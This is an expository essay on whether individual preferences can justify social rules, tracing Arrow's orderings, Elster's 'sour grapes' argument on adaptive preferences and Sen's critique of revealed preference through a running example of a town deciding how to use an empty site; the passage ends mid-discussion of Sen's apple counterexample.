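# Are individual preferences ordered and stable enough to ground social rules? The critiques of Elster and Sen, and the replies

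## What do rules need from the preferences they rest on?

In economics, political theory and moral philosophy, a preference is a comparative evaluation, such as preferring tea to coffee or a new road to a lower tax. People often appeal to preferences to justify voting rules, laws, constitutions and cost-benefit tests. The usual defence of majority voting, for instance, is that it gives voters what they want, or comes as close as it can when they want different things. This assumes that each voter wants something definite, and that the want is a sound basis for a decision. Two critics in particular have questioned this assumption. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster objected that circumstances can produce the preferences by which people judge those circumstances. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that choices do not show preferences in the way economists assume,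 and that nobody can tell from choices alone whether a person is consistent. How much these objections damage a justification depends on what it requires of preferences, and some justifications require far more than others.

Suppose a town votes on whether to use an empty site it owns for a park, housing or a covered market, and housing wins. A resident who wanted the park asks why she should accept the result. The council can reply that it followed the procedure, but if she asks what is good about the procedure, someone will eventually tell her that more people preferred housing. In that answer, preferences are both the information the council takes from the ballots and the standard that makes housing the right result. So if something is wrong with the residents' preferences, the council has bad information and a doubtful standard.

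### Orderings, utility and choice

Most formal work starts from a single relation, weak preference. Ruth, one of the residents, weakly prefers the park to housing if she finds the park at least as good. If she also finds housing at least as good as the park, she is indifferent between them; if she does not, she strictly prefers the park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) discusses two further properties that most applications assume. Writing *xRy* for "x is at least as good as y", they are:

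- completeness: for all x and y, *xRy* or *yRx* (or both);
- transitivity: for all x, y and z, if *xRy* and *yRz*, then *xRz*.

A relation with both properties is a preference ordering. The American economist Kenneth Arrow took the same two properties as axioms in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that began the modern theory of collective choice.

If Ruth ranks the park first, housing second and the market third, an economist can assign the numbers 3, 2 and 1 to the three uses and call them her utilities. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well. Only the order of the numbers matters in an ordinal utility function, so the gap between 100 and 2 does not show that Ruth strongly prefers the park. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, but ordinal utility only records an ordering. For a finite list of options, an ordinal utility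 function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive.

But nobody can see an ordering. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to the mind. On this revealed preference approach, if Ruth takes the park from a set of options (a menu) that also contains housing, her choice reveals the park to be at least as good as housing. Her choices from different menus must then be consistent. The standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if Ruth chooses the park when she could have had housing, she must never choose housing and reject the park from another menu that contains both. As Arrow pointed out, her choices between pairs then determine her choices from larger menus. An observer who has watched Ruth take the park over housing, housing over the market and the park over the market knows that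 she would take the park from all three, and housing if the ground turned out to be too polluted for a park.

Omar, another resident, compares the uses two at a time and decides by the most striking difference. He prefers the park to housing because it is quieter, housing to the market because the town is short of homes, and the market to the park because it would bring in money. Each preference makes sense by itself, but together they mean that for every option there is another he prefers. No option is at least as good, in his view, as both of the others, so the rule "give people what they prefer" can't select one. It still can't if it requires only an option to which he prefers no other.

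The "money pump" is a famous argument against having preferences like Omar's. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents to swap her A for a C, ten more to swap the C for a B, and ten more to get her A back. She then has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has paid already. Even then, the argument shows that cyclic preferences can lose people money, not that people don't have them.

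A person may not need a full ordering of the options. Had Omar known that he preferred the park to both alternatives, he could have left housing and the market unranked and still got what he wanted. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* that guiding a single choice takes much less than completeness and transitivity. That seems right, but public rules rarely serve for a single choice. The demand for an ordering arises because the council wants a procedure that still works when the favourite proves unaffordable or a different site comes up next year.

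### Arrow's problem is a different one

Social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's paper, studies how to get from individual preferences to a collective ranking. In an essay of 1986, Elster, in *The Market and the Forum*, listed what the theory assumes about the people and their preferences:

1. The set of agents is given, so the question of who belongs to the community does not arise.
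2. The set of alternatives is given, so nobody manipulates the agenda.
3. Preferences are given too: they do not change in the course of the political process, and the alternatives on offer do not cause them.
4. Preferences are purely ordinal, so they carry no information about how strongly anybody feels.
5. Preferences are complete and transitive.

Four more items on his list concern the resulting social ranking. It should itself be complete and transitive. It should never put one option above another that everybody prefers. How it ranks two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. It should also respect individuals in other ways, for example by having no dictator and by giving nobody a reason to misreport their preferences.

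Conditions like these are hard to meet together even when the first five assumptions hold. Suppose Ruth ranks the park over housing over the market, Pia ranks housing over the market over the park, and Tom ranks the market over the park over housing. One majority (Ruth and Tom) prefers the park to housing, another (Ruth and Pia) prefers housing to the market, and a third (Pia and Tom) prefers the market to the park, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow's theorem generalises this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, outside the very simplest cases, no procedure can simultaneously accept every combination of individual orderings, always return an ordering, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only individuals' rankings of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

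As a group, Ruth, Pia and Tom resemble Omar, but each of them has a best option, and the council could satisfy any one of them perfectly by ignoring the other two. In Arrow's problem, individuals have orderings but the group has no acceptable one. Elster and Sen raise the earlier problem that individuals may have no usable ordering. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Elster thought the impossibility theorems were not decisive for his purposes, since they result largely from using only ordinal information. He argued that his own objections would stand even if someone found a way to measure and compare how strongly people feel. Arrow's theorem does not apply to Omar, because it covers only combinations of orderings and he does not have one.

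Arrow did not think real preferences were fixed. In a passage reproduced on Quotewise, a quotation site, he takes individual values "as data" that the decision process cannot alter, but mentions earlier economists who had called this assumption unrealistic. He adds that if the method of choice can affect people's values, it becomes much harder to know what it means to prefer one method to another. This is a large concession. A town might compare referendums with council votes by asking which better serves its residents' preferences, but if each method produces different preferences, the question may have two answers, one for each set of preferences.

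### What different justifications require

The Pareto test is a more modest way than Arrow's to justify a rule by preferences. A change passes if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, in their own judgment. Each person only has to compare the proposal with the status quo, without saying how strongly they feel. Even Omar can take part, provided the council puts only one pair of options to him. But the test settles very little. Arrow observed that many different redistributions may pass it, that it gives no basis for choosing between them, and that allowing only changes that hurt nobody makes the status quo sacred.

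Cost-benefit analysis converts gains and losses into money and adds them up, so it needs a money value for each one, not just a ranking of options. Economists often defend the sum with Nicholas Kaldor's principle that x should be chosen over y if the winners under x could compensate the losers and leave everybody better off than under y, even if the winners never pay. Arrow credits Tibor Scitovsky with pointing out that, for some combinations of preferences, this principle favours x over y and also y over x. Its verdicts can therefore be inconsistent even when each individual's preferences are well ordered.

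The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, wanted more still. He defended rule utilitarianism, on which the correct rule for a type of situation is the one that would maximise social utility if everybody followed it. To find out what social utility is, he imagined a person choosing between two societies without knowing which position she would occupy, and with an equal chance of each. If she is rational in the sense of decision theory, she maximises her expected utility, which with *n* positions is

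W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

the average utility of everybody in the society. Ordinal utilities are no use here, because an average of them means nothing. Harsanyi therefore measured strength of preference by the risks a person will take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning the prize as about losing the stake, although the prize is only two hundred times as large.

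Strengths of preference can break the deadlock over the site. Here are some invented utilities that match the three residents' rankings:

| | Park | Housing | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Pia | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Tom | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 5.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Housing wins easily. But people's choices between gambles leave the unit of each person's scale open, so somebody has to decide how Tom's unit compares with Ruth's. Multiplying all of Tom's numbers by three changes neither his ranking nor his attitude to any gamble, but the averages become 8.3, 10.3 and 11.0, and the market wins. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that human beings are otherwise much alike. He admitted that no observation could test this assumption directly. He also assumed that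 each person's preferences form a complete and consistent ordering, which he considered a weak requirement. Much of the evidence about real choices bears on whether that requirement is weak.

Contractarians try to ground rules in agreement alone. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, treat individuals as the only source of value, and call a set of rules legitimate if people could have agreed to it unanimously. They distinguish the choice among rules from the choices people make within rules. People probably can't agree unanimously on how to use a particular site, but everybody might agree to settle such questions by majority vote, including people who will lose some of the votes. Agreement is easier at this level because a rule covers many cases and lasts a long time, so people cannot easily foresee how it will affect them. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price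 of milk, yet he may accept a general rule against political interference in any price. The same uncertainty makes people wary of rules that could lead to disaster. Hardly anybody would agree to pick one citizen by lot and let him imprison whomever he liked, though everybody would have an equal chance of being that citizen.

A contractarian therefore needs Ruth only to accept or refuse a rule. She does not have to rank every possible state of the town, and nobody has to measure how much she cares. But her acceptance gives the rule less support if she would have refused the same rule worded differently, or if the rule itself caused her to accept it.

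| Justification | What makes a rule good | What it needs from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Social choice theory | It turns any set of individual orderings into an acceptable social ordering | Complete, transitive orderings that stay fixed during the process |
| Pareto and cost-benefit tests | Some gain and nobody loses; or the gains exceed the losses in money | A comparison with the status quo; for cost-benefit, also a money value |
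| Rule utilitarianism | Average utility is highest if everybody follows it | Complete, transitive orderings with strengths that are comparable between people |
| Contractarianism | Everybody could agree to it | A settled acceptance or refusal of the rule |

### Four complaints

Critics find different faults in preferences, and each fault is a problem for different entries in the table. The most obvious is inconsistency, where a person's preferences run in a circle, as Omar's do, or change from one week to the next for no reason they can give. Social choice theory and rule utilitarianism then lack the consistent preferences they start from.

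A person's preferences are context-dependent if she chooses differently when the wording, the order of the questions or the default changes but the options stay the same. Her preferences may be orderly within each context, but the council now has two rankings from her and no obvious ground for preferring either. Menu dependence, where adding a third option changes how she ranks the first two, is harder to call a fault, since the new option may give her a reason to rank them differently.

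The endogeneity objection is that institutions and choices help to shape the preferences people use to evaluate them. Residents who grew up beside a park, for example, may favour parks for that reason. Their preferences can still be complete, transitive, stable and honestly reported, so no test of consistency will detect the problem. This is a difficulty for contractarians too, even though they require little of preferences.

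Finally, a person may have a good ordering that the procedure fails to express or measure. Ruth expects the park to lose, so she votes for housing to keep the market out, and the council counts her as a supporter of housing. Elster argued that voting methods under which nobody can gain by voting dishonestly are unattractive in other ways, so any tolerable method leaves some room for false ballots. He concluded that an outcome might look efficient on the ballots even though everybody prefers something else.

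The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preference ranking: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those it could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close. A person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may need more time, or there may be no answer for her to find. Asking her better questions helps only if there is an answer to find.

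Elster and Sen criticise different items on this list. Elster developed his argument in a 1982 essay, "Sour grapes", a 1983 book of the same name and the 1986 essay. He raises the problem of misreported preferences, but his main target is endogeneity, above all when people stop wanting something because it seems out of reach. Sen's papers of 1973 and 1977 deal with the inference from choice to preference. In the second, he stresses that people also act on commitments to other people or to a moral ideal, so what a person chooses need not be what is best for her. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen went further and called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because whether two choices conflict depends on the objectives, values or norms behind them. On his view, breaking the weak axiom does not by itself settle whether a person is irrational. Asking people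 about their reasons might partly meet Sen's objection, since it would supply information that their choices leave out. It would do little to meet Elster's, because people who, like the fox in the fable, have stopped wanting what seems out of reach would sincerely say that they do not want it.

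## Should a want count if it was shaped by what was out of reach?

The fox in the fable cannot reach a bunch of grapes, so he calls them sour and walks away. Elster built an argument against utilitarianism on him in an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), though he thought the same problem faced every theory of justice that starts from what people want. The argument runs:

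1. While the fox thinks he can get the grapes, he would rather eat them than go without.
2. He becomes convinced that he will not get them.
3. That conviction makes him prefer going without.
4. By his present preferences, then, a rule that keeps him from the grapes costs him nothing.
5. But nobody can defend the rule by pointing to those preferences, because his expectation of exclusion produced them.

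| | While the grapes seem within reach | Once they seem out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Eating the grapes | Going without |
| Second choice | Going without | Eating the grapes |
| Does excluding him cost him anything, by this ranking? | Yes | No |

Each column is a valid ordering, and the right-hand one correctly shows that the fox no longer minds being kept out. But his indifference doesn't justify keeping him out, because any exclusion would then be justified once it had discouraged people enough.

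Elster concluded only that it is hard to justify leaving the fox without grapes by appealing to the fox's preferences. Other reasons could still justify it, for example that the farmer owns the grapes or that somebody hungrier needs them.

In the town with the empty site, Pia ranks the park last. Suppose she ranked it first until ten years ago, when the council announced that it would never pay for one. If the council now sells the site to a builder and tells her that she doesn't want a park anyway, its argument is circular in the same way, because it relies on a preference that its own announcement shaped.

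### Sour grapes and its neighbours

Elster calls a want like the fox's an adaptive preference, meaning one that changed unintentionally because an option seemed out of reach. Wants also change in other ways, and Elster spends much of the essay distinguishing them.

| Process | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference | A drive to escape frustration lowers an option that seems out of reach | The fox |
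| Counter-adaptive preference | An option appeals more because it is unavailable | Wanting London when in Paris, and Paris when in London |
| Learning | Experience of an option changes its place in the ranking | A labourer tries city life and finds that he likes it |
| Precommitment | A person removes options because of what she already wants | A couple marry so that neither can leave on a whim |
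| Manipulation | Somebody else deliberately shapes a person's wants | A ruler trains his subjects to be content with little |
| Character planning | A person deliberately changes her own wants to suit her possibilities | A Stoic teaches himself not to want wealth |
| Wishful thinking | A belief about the situation changes, while the ranking stays put | An employee who misses a promotion decides that her bosses fear her ability |

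Counter-adaptive preferences can be ruinous. In an example of Elster's, a person has half a kilo of bread and one and a half kilos of cheese, and always craves more of whichever she has less of. She trades it all for three quarters of a kilo of bread and half a kilo of cheese. Now she is short of cheese, so she trades again, for a quarter of a kilo of bread and three quarters of a kilo of cheese. Each trade looked like an improvement to her, but she ends up with exactly half as much of each food as she started with. Elster took the idea from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. He thought such cravings were less troublesome for ethics than sour grapes, because losing them makes a person both more autonomous and better off, whereas getting over sour grapes may make her more autonomous but less happy.

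The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme form of power is to give other people the desires you want them to have. Elster doubted that rulers can manipulate people's desires on purpose. Contented subjects are useful to a ruler, but that doesn't explain why they are content. On his account, they come to want little because wanting what you can't have is hard to bear. He added that oppressed people may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but this doesn't mean they created the oppression itself.

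For policy, it is difficult to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer prefers the countryside, moves to the city for work, and after a year prefers the city. Sen had argued that an initial reluctance to move does not imply a lasting dislike, which Elster read as support for moving the labourer if he ends up preferring the city. Elster's test of why the preference changed is to send the man back. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something about it, and his later preference should carry more weight because he now knows both lives. If he soon prefers the countryside again, he simply gets used to wherever he is. In that case an ordinal ranking can't settle where he should live, because he ranks whichever place he is living in higher.

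Elster mentions exceptions to the test. An addiction may persist after a person returns to her old surroundings, even though she has learned nothing. A change that came from learning can also be reversed, by learning more or in other ways. A government could in principle let everybody try both lives before deciding, but Elster thinks people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have less character, though they would choose with better information.

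### A condition for autonomous wants

Checking whether people's wants revert when they return to their old circumstances can't separate sour grapes from character planning, because a deliberate change of wants might also be reversible. Elster distinguishes the two by their cause. The Stoic's character planning comes from a desire to have different desires, while the fox's sour grapes come from a drive he doesn't control. This difference sometimes affects the result. Elster associated sour grapes with devaluing what people can't have, and character planning with learning to value what they can. For example, a man in a mediocre marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can learn to appreciate his wife. Elster also thought that adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get.

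Since nobody can usually observe how a want arose, he tentatively proposed a condition on the rankings themselves. Write *xP₁y* when a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* with one set of options available to her, and *xP₂y* when she does so with a different set available. Her wants meet the condition if there are no options *x* and *y*, available or not, for which

*xP₁y* and *yP₂x*.

Elster allows a change in what a person can have to turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but not to reverse a strict preference. In one of his examples, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster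 would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery.

The fox rightly fails this condition. But a fox who stopped caring about grapes would pass, even if his indifference arose in the same way. The labourer who learned to like the city would fail, although Elster welcomes changes like his. And the condition can't be tested on someone whose options have never changed, because she has only one ranking to examine. So the condition is at best evidence of how a want arose.

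Elster also thought there is some reason to suspect adaptation if a person's favourite, out of everything she can imagine, is something she can have, and more reason if she has few options. But this test would also cast suspicion on anyone lucky enough to have what she wants.

### Before and after industry

Elster tested utilitarianism on the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagined people who were content before it, and who afterwards had more, wanted far more still, and were less happy. These invented totals of utility fit his story:

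| | Life before industry | Early industrial life | A richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Judged by industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Before industrialization, people score 10 and wish for nothing else. Afterwards they score 6. They would hate to go back to their old life, which would now give them 3. They long for a richer life, which would give them 12.

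An ordinal utilitarian can only rank the numbers within each row. The top row favours life before industry and the bottom row favours life after it, so he cannot reach a verdict. A cardinal utilitarian can compare 10 with 6, and must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster found this unacceptable because he did not believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy, or that society should solve its problems with tranquillisers. He sided with Friedrich Engels, who thought the old rural life cosy but not worthy of human beings.

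The industrial wants are not obviously any more autonomous, though. In the first two columns, the wants in each row favour the life that produced them. Elster's evidence that people had escaped sour grapes is that they now longed for something they did not have. That is a good reason to think they had not simply adjusted to their circumstances, but a restless craving for novelty would look the same, and he does not count that as autonomous either. He agreed that chasing goods becomes an addiction at some point, but insisted that early industrial workers had not reached it.

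A utilitarian could also reply to Elster by discounting frustration that rests on false beliefs. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US army that Elster discusses, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to the excessive hopes that frequent promotions create. If industrial workers were unhappy for a similar reason, discounting their frustration might lead a utilitarian to favour the Industrial Revolution after all. Elster replied that even people who know that their chances are modest can be acutely dissatisfied, and he wondered whether a moral theory should depend on such facts. But he was not fully confident in either reply, and he told readers that his argument had a gap.

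Elster gives no evidence about what British workers wanted. He would need it to support a claim about what really happened to them, but its absence matters less if the example is only meant to show what a utilitarian could be forced to say.

### Wants that govern other people

All this depends heavily on autonomy, and Elster admitted in 1982 that he could not say what autonomy is. In "The Market and the Forum" he again could not give a positive account of it, but he said that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs. A person with good judgement considers a lot of scattered evidence without giving any piece of it too much weight, and we can recognise such people without a definition. He also suggested that autonomous preferences are those that no irrelevant causal process has shaped, but immediately called this "a singularly unhelpful explanation".

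He then listed some of the irrelevant processes: people may adapt to what is possible, to what others do or to what they have always done, or they may feel an urge to differ from any of these. In every case, he said, the source of the change lies outside the person. But the labourer's experience of the city also came from outside him, so an outside source can't be what makes a process irrelevant.

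The earlier essay offers a more practical test. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and free not to, and knows this, then necessity did not produce her want. The want may have other disreputable causes, but sour grapes is not one of them. A council could use this test. If residents know they could really have a park and still ask for housing, they are not settling for housing because a park is out of reach.

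In "The Market and the Forum", Elster also explained why defects in people's wants matter more in politics than in shops. He accepted consumer sovereignty to the extent that a consumer chooses between things that differ only in how they affect her, but voters choose between outcomes that affect everybody. If Pia has talked herself out of liking parks and stays at home on Sundays, Ruth has no cause for complaint. But if Pia votes against the park for the same reason, Ruth loses it too, and can fairly ask why Pia's resignation should decide the matter.

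Ruth could also object on other grounds. Elster distinguished the autonomy of a preference, which depends on how it arose, from its morality, which depends on what it is a preference for. His clearest examples of immoral wants are spiteful and sadistic ones. He saw no reason why a spiteful want could never be autonomous, and he pointed out that mere conformity may give people admirable desires. If a voter wants decent housing for the poor only because all her neighbours do, her preference is moral but not autonomous.

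Elster inferred from the contrast that politics should be an open and public activity in which people discuss their preferences and may change them, though he had doubts about how well discussion would work. Some of his own reasoning supports caution. People who disagree with everyone around them tend to fall into line because disagreement is uncomfortable, so public debate can itself produce adaptive preferences. The contrast also does not explain what is wrong in the fox's case, since the fox's opinion of the grapes governs only the fox. It shows only that other people have an additional complaint when someone's adaptive preferences govern them too.

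### People who do not complain

Sen met a similar problem in studying poverty. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argued that people who have long been deprived may be used to inequality, hopeless about change and willing to accept the established order as legitimate. For them, "cutting desires to shape" is sensible because it spares them disappointment. A utilitarian who measures happiness or satisfied desires will then find little wrong. Sen thought this should embarrass the utilitarian, because people who are underfed and overworked are deprived however satisfied they are.

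Sen was answering writers who doubted that personal welfare is a usable idea in some traditional societies. Observers had often reported that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, finds the question unintelligible or answers about her family's welfare. Sen accepted that this was an important problem of perception and communication, but replied that such perceptions change when women take paid work or enter politics, and that illness and hunger are bad even for people who have never thought about their welfare. He also suspected that the perceptions help to keep the inequality going, since in his view severe inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

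In Sen's account of bargaining within the family, members of a household gain by cooperating but have to divide the gains. He proposed that, other things equal, a person who values her own well-being less will get a worse deal. She may therefore get less food, schooling or medical care than her brothers or husband, which could weaken her position the next time the household bargains. Unlike the fox, who only misses grapes he no longer wants, she goes without things she still needs because she asks for so little.

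Death rates give some evidence of deprivation that doesn't depend on asking women how they feel. Women seem to live longer than men when both receive similar care. Sen reported about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in less developed countries as a whole. He estimated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average. These figures don't show, however, whether the survivors had lowered their desires.

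Philosophers often cite a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the report as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen drew attention to how widows and widowers answered, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum repeated his account. In her version, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College, 45.6 per cent of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Nussbaum called this a striking contrast with the widows' real situation, because widows tend to have especially poor health and nutrition.

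The percentages have been requoted several times, so the decimals may not be exact, but even a much smaller gap would need explaining. Adaptation is one explanation. The Pomona notes suggest another, that the women may have had other priorities, and a widow might also have been reluctant to complain to an official. Nussbaum contrasts the women's answers with what is generally true of widows, which doesn't establish how many of these women were wrong about their own health.

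The larger difficulty is that the survey asked about health, not wants. A widow who said she was well may still have badly wanted more to eat. If she believed she was healthy when she was not, she had misjudged her situation, which puts her closer to Elster's wishful thinkers than to his fox. The survey is a good reason not to measure people's health by their own reports, but it is weak evidence that deprivation changes what people want.

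The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash finds the term "adaptive preferences" misleading for Sen's claims, because Sen usually makes no claim about preferences when he discusses adaptation. Socioproctology (2024), a blog hostile to Sen, reproduces the passage in order to attack it. Qizilbash's warning is fair, although Sen's remark about cutting desires to shape comes very close to a claim about preferences. Sen's point also doesn't depend on autonomy. He could grant that a woman had thought carefully about her desires and still say that she was hungry. Sen and Williams had already suggested in their introduction that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, since people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom.

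They also described an awkward compromise in which something has value only if somebody wants it, but may have far more value than the strength of that want suggests. Freedom could then be enormously valuable as long as one person wanted it a little, and worthless as soon as she gave up wanting it.

### Resignation and planning

Elster condemned sour grapes but accepted character planning, and his critics have pressed him on how the two differ. Luc Bovens looked for the difference in the preferences a person ends up with. Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) summarises him as holding that a person with sour grapes changes her preference for a particular thing without rethinking what makes things of that type desirable, while a character planner adjusts her reasons as well. Suppose a reporter fails to get a job at a national newspaper and decides that the job wasn't worth having,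 though she still admires other jobs for the qualities this one had. Her opinion of the job no longer fits her opinion of jobs in general. It would fit if she had come to value short hours and local news instead.

David Zimmerman objected that Bovens was wrong to focus on the content of preferences and so overlooked important kinds of adaptation. Colburn agrees. The objection is plausible because a reporter who adapts thoroughly enough will also bring her reasons into line, without deciding to, and her views will then fit together very well.

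Colburn's answer is that covert influence separates the two. An influence is covert if it explains a preference in a way of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox thinks he dislikes the grapes because they are sour. If he saw that he had called them sour only because he could not reach them, their supposed sourness could hardly go on sustaining his dislike. The Stoic, by contrast, knows why he stopped wanting wealth. Colburn holds that covert influence undermines autonomy because the person has not decided on the preference for herself. This partly fills the gap that Elster left. Colburn even allows the planner to use covert means, such as having someone skilled change her preferences without her noticing, because she decided to do so.

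Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences more broadly and let the person herself judge whether hers should count. Suppose a violinist injures her hand and gradually comes to prefer teaching to performing. If she considers her new preference and stands by it, these philosophers see no reason to give it less weight. This seems right about the violinist, who would gain nothing by longing to perform. But it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. A woman who has accepted since childhood that her brothers should eat first may still endorse this after thinking about it. People can also endorse inconsistent preferences on reflection, and hardly anybody could meet a demand for full information about the alternatives.

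Looking for the fault in a lack of autonomy has a more basic problem. A slave might read the Stoics and deliberately train himself not to want his freedom. He would have planned his character without covert influence, and he would endorse the result. His owner still couldn't defend slavery by saying that the slave doesn't mind it. Zimmerman worried that Elster could not distinguish character planning from this sort of self-abnegation, in which people deliberately get rid of desires that drastically narrow options have made painful. The argument about the fox may not depend on whether he can. The slave's want came from his slavery just as surely as if he had acquired it without noticing, so the circle in step 5 remains. Elster seems to have been mistaken in thinking that planning posed no such problem.

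### Cause, content or constraint

Writers on development have often called the preferences of poor women in poor countries adaptive, which is a way of discounting what these women say. Some philosophers, including Serene Khader, doubt that development should aim to satisfy people's preferences, because preferences can be distorted. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that some discounting is unavoidable, because anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more important than others. She also holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy.

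One of Nussbaum's cases is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. In Nussbaum's account, Vasanti seems to have thought at the time that abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

Unlike the fox, who stopped wanting the grapes, Vasanti never stopped thinking that abuse was bad. She may well have ranked a marriage without violence first, her actual marriage second, and leaving with nowhere to go third. Nussbaum does not report such a ranking, but it fits her account, and there is nothing defective about it. Anybody who asked Vasanti about all three options would have learned that her situation was terrible by her own standards. She lacked a decent alternative and the idea that she had rights which her husband was violating. An outsider who attributed her staying to distorted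 preferences would mistake the effect of her circumstances for a fault in her mind.

Comfortable people also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, but they are less likely to be told that those preferences don't count. For example, a resident who has always had a large garden may sincerely see no need for a public park.

In the fox's case, the fault can't lie in the content of the want, because there is nothing wrong with not wanting grapes. Content matters when a want is spiteful or cruel, regardless of how the want arose.

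Injustice doesn't fully explain the problem either, though it does make the slave's case much worse than the violinist's. Slavery would be just as unjust if the slave still longed for freedom, so his change of heart is not what makes it wrong. The circle can also appear where nobody has acted unjustly. Suppose the council could not afford a park ten years ago, and Pia gave up the idea. If it has the money now, the council still can't cite her lack of interest as a reason not to build one, because its earlier refusal produced that lack of interest.

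Elster's account of which causes discredit a want was too broad in one way and too narrow in another. Nearly every want is shaped partly by what was available, and most are not discredited by that. The problem arises when someone uses a want to defend the constraint that produced it. If a violinist comes to prefer teaching after her hand is injured, her preference is an excellent reason to give her pupils. But if a careless surgeon caused the injury, her preference would be no defence for him. The same preference can be sound evidence for one decision and worthless for another, and we can tell which without defining autonomy.

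However, the council needs to know what caused the preference, which a ballot doesn't record, and the causes are rarely simple. Pia may have lost interest in parks partly because of the council and partly because her children grew up. The council also can't simply restore her old ranking, since she was ten years younger when she held it. Elster concluded that ethics needs history, because two people can have identical preferences but have formed them in quite different ways.

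## Does a choice show what a person prefers?

The council can't learn from a ballot why Pia stopped liking parks, and Sen doubted that it could even learn what she prefers. To infer a ranking from her choices, an observer must first check that they are consistent, and Sen objected that nobody can do this by looking at choices alone. He also objected that the resulting ranking may be a poor guide to what is good for the person.

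### Checking choices against each other

Let *C(S)* be what somebody chooses from a menu *S*. It may contain several options, if she would be equally happy with any of them. Two conditions matter most here:

- contraction consistency: if *x* is in *C(T)*, and *S* is a smaller menu that contains *x* and otherwise only options from *T*, then *x* is in *C(S)*;
- the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, she never takes *y* and rejects *x* from another menu.

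Contraction consistency, also called property α or Chernoff's condition, is hard to dispute. Somebody who takes the apple from a bowl holding an apple, a pear and an orange should still take the apple if the orange is removed. Baccelli (2013) describes contraction consistency as the weakest of the classic conditions in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, a philosophical note on Sen's 1993 paper.

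The weak axiom is stronger than contraction consistency, because any choices that break contraction consistency also break the weak axiom. Suppose Ruth breaks contraction consistency by taking the park from a long menu and rejecting it from a shorter one. She must have taken something else from the shorter menu, say housing, which was on the long menu too. She has then chosen the park over housing once and housing over the park once, which the weak axiom forbids. But she can also break the weak axiom without breaking contraction consistency. She might take the park when the third option is a market, take housing when the third option is a car park, and be equally happy with either when there is no third option.

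Anyone who always chooses the top option in a single ordering satisfies both conditions, because the best of many options is also the best of any smaller group that includes it. Violating contraction consistency therefore seems to prove that a person is not following an ordering.

### The last apple and the cup of tea

In Sen's best-known counterexample, a dinner guest takes an apple if the fruit basket holds two, but not if it holds only one.

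| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Apple A, nothing | Nothing |
| Apple A, apple B, nothing | Apple A |

She takes apple A when the basket holds two apples but takes nothing when apple A is the only one left, which violates contraction consistency. She also violates the weak axiom, since she picks apple A over nothing and then nothing over apple A. The same violations occur if she takes apple B from the full basket, because she would then refuse apple B if it were the only one left. Yet nobody would call her confused. She likes apples but doesn't want to be rude, and it is polite to take one only if another remains.

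This is menu dependence, and some rules of politeness produce it repeatedly. Baccelli extends another of Sen's cases to a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes slice 1 when there are two slices, slice 2 when the host adds a larger one, slice 3 when he adds one larger still, and so on. Each addition breaks the condition again, though she follows one simple rule.

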